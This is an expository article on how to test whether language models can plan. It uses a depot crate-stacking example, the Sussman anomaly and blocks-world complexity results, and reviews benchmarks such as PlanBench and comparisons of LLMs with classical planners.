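# Measuring planning in language models: arithmetic, retrieval and parsing as rival explanations

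## What planning is and what a record of events can test

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal, by considering the actions' consequences. A dispatcher who works out the order in which to load a lorry is planning, and so is a chess player who thinks through a line of moves before touching a piece. Researchers want to know whether language models can plan too. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it builds an answer by predicting one token at a time.

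One way to test whether a language model can plan is to give it an event record, an ordered list of things that happened, and ask a question that takes several steps to answer. The entries may be moves in a game, deliveries, bank transactions or appointments. A wrong answer may come from poor planning, but it may also come from an addition error, a missed entry or a misread format, and a right answer may have needed no planning at all. Psychologists have long had this difficulty with people. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe planning as an internal process that nobody can observe. Researchers mostly infer it by fitting a computational model to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them.

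### The depot record

Take a depot with three bays and this morning's record:

- 09:05: crate A (25 kg) set down in bay 1
- 09:12: crate C (40 kg) stacked on A
- 09:20: crate B (30 kg) set down in bay 2

Bay 3 is empty. Workers can move one crate at a time, only from the top of a stack, to an empty bay or onto another stack. Each move takes 7 minutes, and work starts at 09:25.

| Name | Question | Answer | What the answer takes |
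|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which crate arrived at 09:20? | B | Finding one entry |
| Total | What does bay 1 hold in total? | 65 kg | Finding two entries and adding 25 and 40 |
| Top crate | Which crate is on top in bay 1? | C | Following what happened in bay 1 |
| Rearrangement | What is the shortest way to get A on B on C? | C to bay 3, B onto C, A onto B | Choosing moves for what they make possible later |
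| Deadline | Can the workers finish that by 09:50? | Yes, at 09:46 | The same choice of moves, then 3 × 7 minutes added to 09:25 |

The number of steps in a question is a poor guide to whether it calls for planning. All five questions look like multi-step work on the same data, but the lookup, total and top-crate questions concern things that have already happened, so answering them doesn't require choosing an action. That would still be true if bay 1 held fifty crates and the total took forty-nine additions. The rearrangement question is short by comparison, but it does require a choice. At 09:25 the workers have four legal first moves: C can go onto B or to bay 3, and B can go onto C or to bay 3. Of the 64 possible sequences of three legal moves, exactly one builds the required stack.

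The depot example also shows how easily a researcher can mistake a parsing error for a planning error. Suppose a model misparses the 09:12 entry and places A on top of C. It may then answer the rearrangement question with "A to bay 3, B onto C, A onto B". This is the shortest plan for the depot as the model parsed it, but in the real depot the first move is illegal because A is underneath C. A researcher who sees only the answer would probably blame bad planning. On the deadline question, the model still gets the mark despite the same misreading, because three moves still end at 09:46. A model that overlooks the buried crate, counts two moves and arrives at 09:39 also gets the mark, while a model that plans perfectly but gets the clock arithmetic wrong may not.

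Misreading is a confound here, meaning something other than the ability being measured that could produce the same score. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) use the term "capability entanglement" for cases where a single score on a benchmark (a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) mixes planning with language parsing, retrieval, tool use and formatting. Parsing, retrieval, arithmetic and state tracking are component skills when a planning task also requires them.

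This weakens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, can't be measured directly, so researchers rely on indicators. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another, and agree less with tests of something else. If models' scores on rearrangement questions followed their scores on total questions as closely as they followed their scores on other planning problems, there would be little reason to call the rearrangement score a measure of planning in particular.

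Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found weaknesses of this sort in almost all of them. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required answers in a specific structured format, which can itself be a challenge. They recommend measuring such extra demands separately. In the depot, this means also giving the model the lookup, total and top-crate questions as control tasks, which use the same material and need the component skills but no planning. If a model cannot tell which crate is on top in bay 1, its failure to rearrange the crates is weak evidence about its planning.

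### States, actions and plans

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that has worked on such problems since the 1960s, has exact terms for all this. Its simplest case is classical planning, which Katz and colleagues define through six elements. In the depot they are as follows:

- The set of states, *S*, contains every possible arrangement. Three crates in three bays can stand in 60 different ways.
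- The initial state, *s*₀, is the arrangement at 09:25: C on A in bay 1, B in bay 2, nothing in bay 3.
- The goal states, *S*_G, are the arrangements that satisfy the goal. There are three, since the stack A on B on C may stand in any bay.
- The applicable actions, *A*(*s*), are the moves that the rules allow in state *s*.
- The transition function, *f*, gives the state that results from an action: *s*′ = *f*(*a*, *s*).
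- The cost, *c*, is 7 minutes a move.

A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from *s*₀ to a state in *S*_G. The three-move plan costs 21 minutes and no plan is cheaper: A and B each have to move to reach their places, and C has to move because it sits on A. (Durations and deadlines normally belong to a richer variant called temporal planning. In the depot one move follows another, so adding up costs is enough.)

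Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL task has two parts, a domain and a problem. The domain defines the types of object and the actions, along with each action's preconditions and effects. In the depot, one precondition for moving a crate would be that nothing stands on it. The problem lists the particular crates and bays, the initial state and the goal.

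A PDDL problem gives the initial state, whereas an event record gives only the events that produced it. This matters for testing because a model has to start from an empty depot and apply the three entries in order before it can plan from the depot record. Working out the state that results from a series of events or actions is called state tracking. The task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests only state tracking. The model reads about boxes, their contents and a series of operations on them, and then has to give the contents of one box.

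State tracking and planning use the same transition function. In state tracking, the model is given the events and only has to apply *f* to them. In planning, it has to find the actions itself. It must track state to establish where the crates are, and if it plans by look-ahead (considering the consequences of an action before choosing it), it must also work out the state that each move it considers would produce. A model that loses track of the crates will therefore plan badly even if its way of choosing moves is sound.

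The 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one empty square, makes the same mix of demands. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to test models without code or other tools. The models had to keep track of the board, follow the rules for legal moves and choose moves that eventually reached the goal. An unsolved puzzle does not by itself show which of these went wrong. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 problems that tests some of these skills separately. Its eight types of question include which actions are applicable now (in the depot, the four moves listed above), what a given action would change, whether a given sequence reaches the goal, and what the next action should be.

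Execution, finally, is carrying out steps that have already been chosen. A model that is given the three depot moves and asked for the finishing time only has to execute. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for failures of planning or reasoning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running sum. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The experiment shows that models can fail at long tasks that require no planning. A separate test would be needed to show whether execution also caused a particular failure on another benchmark.

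Those models had to answer directly. A model can also produce a chain of thought, intermediate text that works towards the answer before giving it. The name doesn't establish that the model is reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper which popularised the method explicitly left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out a long chain of this kind before it answers. Sinha and colleagues report that, without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of their summing task in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. The task contained no planning, so if a model's planning score jumps when it starts to write things down, the gain may likewise come from better tracking of crates and clock times.

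### Competing definitions of planning

In automated planning, any valid sequence of actions is a plan, however the solver found it, although most modern planners find theirs by searching through states. The depot is similar to Blocksworld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks on a table, but smaller. Katz and colleagues note that a fixed recipe can solve every Blocksworld task without any search: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. In the depot, following this recipe means moving C to bay 3, then B onto C, then A onto B, which happens to be the shortest plan. A model could therefore answer the rearrangement question perfectly without comparing any alternatives. Katz and colleagues do not object to such recipes, but they warn against generalising from problems that these recipes can solve to planning as a whole.

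Cognitive scientists define planning by the process behind a decision. Kuperwajs and colleagues define it as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one with the highest expected value. They call a decision-maker that does this model-based, because it relies on a model of how the environment responds to actions. A model-free decision-maker instead repeats what brought rewards before in the same or similar situations. The model-based method is slower, but it can handle situations the decision-maker has never met.

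Model-based planning and model-free learning have proved hard to tell apart from behaviour. In the classic experiment, the two-step task, a person's first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and the second choice may bring a reward. When a reward follows a rare transition, someone with a model of the task should take the rarity into account, whereas a model-free learner will not. People appeared to mix both methods. But later studies found that sophisticated model-free learning can look model-based, and that planning with wrong assumptions about the task can look model-free.

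Work on animals suggests getting round this problem by making habits useless. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, changed the start and the goal on every trial in a maze of 36 linked towers. They also used a computer to pick layouts in which the shortest route often began by leading away from the goal. Across 59,651 runs, the mice strongly favoured the shortest path, which neither a fixed habit nor simply heading towards the goal would explain well. A language model's training text may contain thousands of block-stacking problems, so performance on an unfamiliar arrangement is better evidence about planning than performance on a familiar one.

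Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, bring a strict version of the process definition to language models. They treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which at each state picks the action with the best immediate score:

π(*s*) = the action *a* in *A*(*s*) that maximises *r*(*s*, *a*, *f*(*a*, *s*))

where *r* scores the step itself and ignores everything after it. In the depot, a policy that scored each move by how much of the goal held immediately afterwards would put B onto C at once and bury A under both. Wang and colleagues prove that for any target value *M* there is an environment in which a greedy policy earns nothing while the best course of action earns at least *M*. They also ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on questions that it had to answer by moving through a network of linked facts. When they forced a correct first step,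 greedy choice did as well as look-ahead, which places most of the damage at the first decision.

The proof is sound for policies of this type, but it depends on the scores being short-sighted. If the score of a step already reflected everything that would follow, picking the highest one would be correct. The proof also does not show that every chain of thought is greedy. A reasoning model can write down a move, notice that it buries A and try another, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does. Another process definition is based on the network's internal representations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning if it represents a later word in advance and that representation shapes the words leading up to it.

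Much of the literature on AI agents (systems that use a language model to act over many steps) defines planning far more loosely. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, describes it as breaking a task into subtasks and revising the result in response to feedback. The taxonomy in *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) starts from a formal definition close to the classical one but also includes reflection, memory and the use of external planning software. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, including which information to retrieve. By that standard even the total question involves a little planning, because the model has to decide to find the entries for bay 1, read off the weights and add them. A model that answered it correctly would get credit for planning under the broad definition but not under the classical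 one. Disputes over terms are common in the field. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 47.8% of the benchmark papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition.

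## Which questions about a record of events require planning

If a procedure can always answer a question about an event record correctly without choosing among actions, a correct answer to that question is no evidence of planning. This test comes from formal analysis and works for both the classical definition of planning and the process definitions. The table applies it to seven kinds of question.

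| Kind of question | Example from the depot | Is there a procedure with no choice of action? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which crate arrived at 09:20? | Yes: scan the entries |
| Total | What does bay 1 hold in total? | Yes: scan and add |
| Replay | Which crate is on top in bay 1? | Yes: apply the entries in order |
| Next event | What will probably happen next? | Yes: go by what followed in past records |
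| Checking a plan | Does "C to bay 3, B onto C, A onto B" reach the goal? | Yes: apply the moves and compare the result with the goal |
| Deadline | Can the workers finish by 09:50? | Only if the question supplies the moves, or if the deadline is very early or very late |
| Producing a plan | Which moves build A on B on C? | No, but a fixed rule may be enough to pick the moves |

### Replaying, predicting and checking

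Nebel and Backstrom's *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* studies temporal projection, which means working out the consequences of a set of events. When the order is known, a program can replay the events one by one in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the record's length.

This changes when the record leaves out the times of events. Nebel and Backstrom give the example of a robot that makes two trips, one to phone its owner from room A and one to recharge in room B. Each trip is three events in a fixed order, but the trips can interleave in any way, so there are 20 possible orders. In some of them, the robot is still in room B when it is due to move from the hall to room A, so that move has no effect and the phone call fails. Nebel and Backstrom prove that deciding whether a given fact could be true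 after such a set of events is NP-complete, even if each event only replaces one fact with another. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem can be verified quickly given a suitable example, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case.

Neither the difficulty of a question nor the number of steps needed to answer it is a good guide to whether it requires planning. Removing the times from the depot record and shuffling the entries would make the top-crate question harder, but it would still not require planning.

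Predicting the next event is an established business task called predictive process monitoring. Wang and Damiani (2026), in *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network*, describe it as forecasting the next activity, the remaining time or the outcome of a process from past logs. Their own network generates whole sequences of events by learning which activities tend to follow which, then looking for the best-scoring complete path that respects those transitions. It scores paths by how well they fit past behaviour and has no goal to reach, so comparing them is only a little like planning. In the depot, such a system might predict another delivery at about 09:27, because deliveries have been arriving every seven or eight minutes. Prediction may well take planning when the next event is a decision by someone who plans, such as a strong chess player's next move.

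Checking a plan means applying each move in turn, confirming that the rules allow it, and comparing the final state with the goal. Katz and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time in classical planning. Nebel and Backstrom show that checking remains tractable for plans that leave the order of some steps open, provided that each action always has the same effects. Projection, however, is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for the same plans. A plan is valid only if it works in every allowed order, so a checker can reject it after finding one precondition that might fail. Projection also has to account for the orders in which some events fail.

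Answering "Is this the shortest plan?" means ruling out every shorter plan, although the question looks like another check. Katz and colleagues classify the general version as PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete and probably harder. A model that is shown a valid five-move plan for the depot has to find a shorter one before it can call the plan wasteful.

### The Sussman anomaly

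The depot's rearrangement problem is an instance of the Sussman anomaly, a three-block puzzle that Allen Brown proposed and Gerald Sussman popularised in the 1970s. It exposed a weakness in planners that used a goal-by-goal strategy, achieving the parts of a goal one at a time without checking whether one blocks another. The goal here has two halves, A on B and B on C. As Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, show, a planner that completes either half first has to undo it:

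- **A on B first.** The workers move C to bay 3 and A onto B. B is now underneath A, so they have to take A off again, move B onto C and put A back. That makes five moves, ending at 10:00.
- **B on C first.** One move puts B onto C, but C is still on top of A, which now lies under two crates. The workers have to move B to bay 2, C to bay 3, B back onto C and A onto B. This also makes five moves and ends at 10:00.

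Either order takes at least five moves. A planner that started with the goal of B on C and then pursued only A on B would put A onto B in bay 2 while C was still in bay 3, and would need seven moves in all (10:14).

The three-move plan starts by moving C to bay 3, which achieves neither half of the goal, and ends at 09:46. With a 09:50 deadline, a model that plans goal by goal should answer "no", so the question separates the two strategies. Any deadline from 09:46 up to 09:59 would also separate them. With a deadline of 10:05, the goal-by-goal model would also answer "yes", using its five-move plan, and the question would no longer distinguish the strategies.

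A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model looked ahead, because a simple rule from Gupta and Nau, like the fixed recipe for Blocksworld, finds the three-move plan without search. If a block can go straight to its final place, the rule moves it there. Otherwise, it moves a free block to the table (in the depot, the floor of an empty bay) if the goal does not put that block on top of another.

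A bare "yes" is even weaker evidence, because a model can get it by counting. Gupta and Nau note that every misplaced block has to move at least once, and they prove that their rule needs at most two moves for each. All three crates in the depot are misplaced, so the work takes three to six moves and ends between 09:46 and 10:07. A model can answer questions about any deadline outside that range by counting alone. The 09:50 deadline falls inside the range, but a model that assumes one move per misplaced crate will get 09:46 and still answer correctly without having found a plan.

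### Any plan or the shortest plan

To defeat the counting shortcut, a problem must contain what Gupta and Nau call a deadlock. Suppose crate P stands on R and crate Q on S, and the goal is to swap P and Q. Neither can go straight to its place, because each stands on the crate that the other needs. One of them has to wait on the floor, which costs an extra move. In general, the shortest plan has this length:

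*m* − *q* + *r*

where *m* is the number of blocks, *q* the number already in their final places and *r* the smallest number of extra moves that will break all the deadlocks. In the Sussman anomaly *r* is zero, which is why counting works.

When several deadlocks overlap, the choice of which block to set aside starts to matter. One of Gupta and Nau's examples has six deadlocks. Setting block j aside breaks three of them, while setting aside a, d or g breaks only two each. But every plan that sets j aside takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plans take 15, because a, d and g have to be set aside in any case, and once they are, j can go straight to its place. A solver that picks the move with the largest immediate benefit will set j aside and miss the shortest plans.

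Finding a plan of any length is easier than finding the shortest one. The fixed recipe moves no block more than twice, and the time needed to write down its plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to deadlocks. Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain, and translates it into a question about which blocks to set aside. The yes-or-no question of whether a plan of *L* moves or fewer exists is NP-complete. The depot's deadline question has this form, with *L* = 3, because 25 minutes at 7 minutes a move leaves time for three moves.

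These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so a particular problem can still be easy. The depot has only 60 possible arrangements, which a person could search with pencil and paper, and a problem with hundreds of blocks may contain no deadlock.

Floor space also matters, because with more crates than bays the workers cannot spread everything out, and the usual recipe fails. Gupta and Nau show that with room for at least three stacks, it is still easy to find some plan by piling everything into two temporary stacks and building from there, but finding the shortest plan remains NP-hard. If the workers also cannot put a crate on a smaller one, even the shortest plan can be very long, as in the Towers of Hanoi. With three bays, moving a tower of ten crates from one bay to another takes 1,023 moves, or about five days at the depot's pace.

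All this affects how researchers should score answers. Katz and colleagues describe two common methods. Coverage gives 1 for any valid plan and 0 otherwise. The International Planning Competition's score for plan quality is *c*\*/*c*, the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the plan submitted. In the depot, the two methods give:

| Answer | Moves | Finish | Coverage | *c*\*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
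| Shortest plan | 3 | 09:46 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A on B first | 5 | 10:00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B on C first, then strictly A on B | 7 | 10:14 | 1 | 0.43 |

Coverage gives the shortest plan the same score as either goal-by-goal answer. The ratio distinguishes them, but solvers that don't search can still score well on it. Gupta and Nau's rule scores at least 0.5 on every Blocksworld problem, and will usually score higher. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux tested fast methods that handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and found that the plans were on average well under twice the optimal length.

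A more informative measure would be how often a model finds a shortest plan on problems with several deadlocks, because that rate is useful evidence of the model's strategy. Katz and colleagues might object, since they call it meaningless to count how often a planner that offers no guarantee of optimality happens to find an optimal plan. That makes sense in a contest between optimal planners, where the guarantee is what matters, but a researcher studying a model's strategy has a different purpose.

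Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether plans from Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, were valid and, separately, whether they were the shortest possible. In their standard set, each tower held at most one of the blocks that the goal mentioned. A fixed recipe is optimal for such problems: clear whatever lies above each goal block, then stack the goal blocks. This let them calculate the length of the shortest plan with a formula. In a harder set, they put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could interfere with the other. The share of problems solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%, and valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary, but the success rate stayed at about 58% and so would not have revealed the change on its own. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model resorted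 to a less efficient way of clearing towers. The 21% is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision", so the size of the drop deserves some caution.

### Why one score cannot identify the cause

Even with the right scoring method, a single success rate has too many possible causes. Take a model that always chooses the right moves but sometimes slips on the component skills. At each step it parses the relevant entry correctly with probability 0.98, retrieves the right information with probability 0.97 and does the arithmetic correctly with probability 0.95. (These rates are invented for illustration.) If one slip ruins the answer, its chance of completing ten steps is

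(0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

A second model might never misread an entry or miscalculate, but find the right plan for only 36% of the problems. Both models would score 36%, although the first plans perfectly and the second plans poorly. Testing them on more problems of the same kind won't distinguish them, because it only makes the estimate of 36% more precise.

If the researcher supplied all the sums, the perfect planner's score would rise to about 60% and the flawless calculator's would stay at 36%. If the researcher supplied the plan instead, the flawless calculator's score would rise to 100% and the perfect planner's would not change.

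The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one error doesn't change the chance of another, and that error rates stay constant from step to step. Both assumptions may not hold. Some mistakes occur together, as when a model misunderstands the date format and misreads every entry. If the 2% parsing risk applied once to the whole record instead of at each step, the perfect planner's score would rise to 43%. Wang and Damiani warn that a model that generates a sequence step by step can also build on its earlier mistakes, so that later steps go wrong more often.

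Self-correction has the opposite effect. If the first model rereads its work and repairs half of its faulty steps before they affect the result, its success rate per step rises from 0.903 to about 0.952, and its score over ten steps rises from 36% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, it scores 91%. Whether a step ends up correct depends on what the model does later, so multiplying the original rates no longer gives the correct score.

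Reasoning models seem to do at least some checking of their own work. The summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that Bohnet and colleagues print include passages where the model checks its plan and its block names against the initial state. In their largest set of problems, the model kept finding optimal plans up to a considerable size, then began to fail often. If it had made errors independently and at a constant rate, its score would have declined steadily from the start. Failed attempts also tended to have the longest reasoning, which they take as a sign that the model was running out of room. If so, its error rate depended on the length of the problem, and its score on long problems could not be predicted from its errors on short ones.

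### When a multi-step task is a planning problem

Katz and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), warn on their conference poster that "a multi-step task is not automatically a planning problem". They ask researchers to define a task's states, actions, goals and assumptions, and what counts as a solution, before running any tests. They also ask researchers to have an independent program check the answers.

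The paper proposes checking whether the order of decisions matters, as it does in the depot example. A Sudoku can be written as a planning problem in which each action fills a square, but the finished grid is the same whichever square comes first, so general-purpose constraint solvers are a better standard of comparison than planners. The same applies to many questions about appointments. Finding times for five meetings so that none clash requires choices, and possibly a lot of search, but the order in which the model sets the times does not affect the result.

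Katz and colleagues also describe opposing views, including the view that planning with language models is a different problem and needs different norms. People often use these models in open-world settings, where the possible actions are not fully specified, the goal may shift, some facts are hidden and nobody has written down what each action does. Strict validity tests might then penalise systems that are useful in practice. They accept that this objection is strong when a task has no precise states, actions or goals to check against. They reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone formalises them, and that researchers should look for a well-defined variant that fits.

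For event records the reply is convincing, because the likely complications already have formal counterparts. A missing entry leaves the initial state uncertain, which is the subject of conformant planning. A crane that sometimes drops its load requires probabilistic planning. A researcher who generates the records also knows the true state and can check every answer. The reply is less convincing for a request such as "reorganise the depot so that the afternoon goes smoothly". A manager could reasonably prefer one answer to another without being able to state a goal test, and saying that the task is not planning does not settle how to judge the answers. However, such a task cannot easily provide evidence about planning in particular.

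Katz and colleagues also consider the objection that guarantees don't matter if a system works. A model can propose plans until a checker accepts one. They answer that this is practical only when valid plans are common enough among the proposals, and that valid plans can become extremely rare in longer problems. In the depot, one in 64 of the legal three-move sequences is correct, so a program that drew sequences at random would need 64 attempts on average, without planning. A success rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many attempts the model had.

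### Parts of planning or confounds?

A defender of existing benchmarks could still argue that state tracking and arithmetic are parts of planning, not confounds. Nobody can choose a sensible move without knowing where the crates are, and Katz and colleagues' own list of planning variants includes temporal planning and numeric planning, in which actions change quantities. On this view, a model that can't add can't plan in numeric domains and deserves its low score.

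Computer scientists had a version of this argument in the early 1990s. In *On the Computational Complexity of Planning and Story Understanding*, Backstrom (1992) argues against the suggestion that temporal projection is the basic problem underlying planning, plan checking and story understanding. His work with Nebel gives the clearest counterexample. If each event only replaces one fact with another, projection is NP-hard when the order of events is only partly specified, but finding the shortest plan is easy. The planner only needs a route from the initial fact to the goal and can leave out all other actions, whereas projection must account for every listed event. Nebel and Backstrom conclude that projection "may not be a necessary ingredient" of planning.

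The theorem shows that planning does not always include the whole problem of projection. This matters less for the depot, where the times are known and projection is easy. The planner there has to replay the record in any case to find its starting state.

For arithmetic, the answer depends on whether the result can change which moves are best. In the original deadline question it can't, because the model chooses its three moves before it adds 21 minutes to 09:25. But suppose the floor of bay 3 can bear only 90 kg. The finished stack weighs 25 + 30 + 40 = 95 kg, so the workers can't build it there. They have to move B to bay 3, C to bay 2, B onto C and A onto B, which takes four moves and ends at 09:53, too late for the deadline. A model that miscalculates the total weight as 85 kg will therefore choose the wrong moves.

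In the version with the weight limit, arithmetic is part of planning in the full sense, but a researcher would still want to know whether arithmetic caused the failure. A calculator would fix the failure if the model considered the right options but miscalculated and got 85, but a model that never considered the weight limit would still choose the same three moves.

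## What benchmark scores show

Most published evidence about planning in language models consists of scores for finished plans or final answers, and these scores have risen fast. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the small block-stacking problems in one test. By 2026, the best model in a much harder test had solved slightly more problems than prize-winning planning software. How much of this rise reflects better planning depends on what the problems require and how researchers scored the answers.

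### PlanBench and the early failures

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) built *PlanBench* because most claims about planning at the time rested on common-sense tasks, where a model might retrieve a plan from what it had learned in training. They used two domains familiar to planning researchers: Blocksworld, with 600 problems, and Logistics, with 285 problems in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities.

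A program generates each problem in PDDL and translates it into English with templates. The prompt contains the rules, the new problem and usually one solved example, and the model writes a plan. Another program translates the plan back into PDDL, and a plan checker runs it from the initial state. An answer counts as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it, so formatting errors also lower the score.

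PlanBench has eight kinds of task, and only two of them (producing a plan and producing the cheapest plan) are planning problems in the full sense. The Blocksworld scores were:

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Produce the cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Check a plan and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Give the state after a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
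| Replan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Extend the pattern of an example plan | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse part of an example plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |

Both models are several generations old, but people still cite these figures as evidence that language models retrieve plans instead of working them out. InstructGPT-3's scores fit that view. It rarely solved a new problem, yet it scored 77.8% when the prompt already contained the same problem with its solution and only the order of the goals had changed, so that it could succeed by copying the solution. As Bohnet and colleagues summarise it, the wider claim is that models can't simulate how actions change a state and rely on approximate retrieval instead.

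GPT-4's scores also fit the explanation that it loses track of the blocks. Given a series of legal actions, it described the resulting state correctly slightly less often than it produced a correct plan. This test of state tracking is strict, because one wrong fact about any block makes the whole answer wrong, but losing track of the blocks that often could account for many of the bad plans.

A valid plan also doesn't show how the model produced it. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, a yellow block stands on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, unnecessarily moved red there too, and then put orange on red. PlanBench counts picking up and putting down as separate actions, so the checker accepted a plan with six actions where four would do. GPT-4 may have been following a fixed procedure of putting every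 block on the table first.

### Language models against planning software

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used up to 477, in problems where some plans run to more than 1,000 actions. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

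- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies
- Floortile: robots painting a pattern on a floor
- Miconic: carrying passengers in a lift
- Rovers: planetary vehicles collecting samples and sending back data
- Sokoban: pushing boxes to marked squares on a grid
- Spanner: collecting spanners and using them to tighten nuts at a gate
- Transport: delivering packages by vehicle

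Each model had one attempt per task, without tools. The prompt contained the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. An independent program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three general-purpose planners on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

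They then repeated the test with obfuscation, replacing every name with a random string. This makes no difference to the planners, which never use the meaning of a name.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
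| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The early finding that language models cannot solve planning problems on their own no longer holds. Models also depend less on familiar words than they once did. Removing familiar names eliminated all 20 of GPT-4.1's successes, about a quarter of GPT-5's and only 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the planners is weaker, because it leads Scorpion Maidu by only 11 tasks. With one attempt per task, its total has a standard deviation of up to about nine tasks from chance alone, if attempts succeed or fail independently. Such noise is visible in the Blocksworld results, where Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 tasks with random names but only 35 with ordinary ones, although the random names are very unlikely to have helped.

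Results also vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 Childsnack tasks, compared with 31 for the best planner. In Rovers, it solved only 16, compared with 34 for the best planner. The planners also use far fewer computing resources than the language models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

### What plan length adds

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by following a fixed procedure. In another study, the lengths of Gemini's plans show that it sometimes clears only the blocks it has to.

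The smallest problem in one of Bohnet and colleagues' sets has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving those ten to the table and then placing block 3 takes 22 actions. Unstacking all six towers first would also work, but it would take 90. Gemini 3 Pro produced the 22-action plan, so it can't have been following the recipe of unstacking every tower first.

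Their appendix gives results for four sets of problems:

| Set of problems | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, height and goals all increase | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Towers get taller, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The success rate of about 58% quoted in the previous section comes from the main text and is wrong. These counts give rates of 33% with one goal block per tower and 36% with two, which still contrast with the falling share of shortest plans.

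The counts also help to explain the claim that the model tracks the optimum almost perfectly. In the three sets with no more than one goal block per tower, 38 of the 43 valid plans were as short as possible, compared with 5 of 18 when each tower had two. Problem size doesn't explain the difference. On a problem with only eight towers and two goal blocks in each, Gemini 3 Pro took 110 actions, while the shortest possible plan, which LAMA found, had 84.

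The 38 shortest plans are weak evidence of look-ahead because the simple clear-and-stack rule always gives a shortest plan in those sets. The model also used about 47 reasoning tokens per action whether the plan was short or long, as a fixed procedure would. A search through alternatives would usually take more tokens per action as the problems grew. The two-block set is a better test of planning because the simple rule doesn't work there, and the model usually failed on it.

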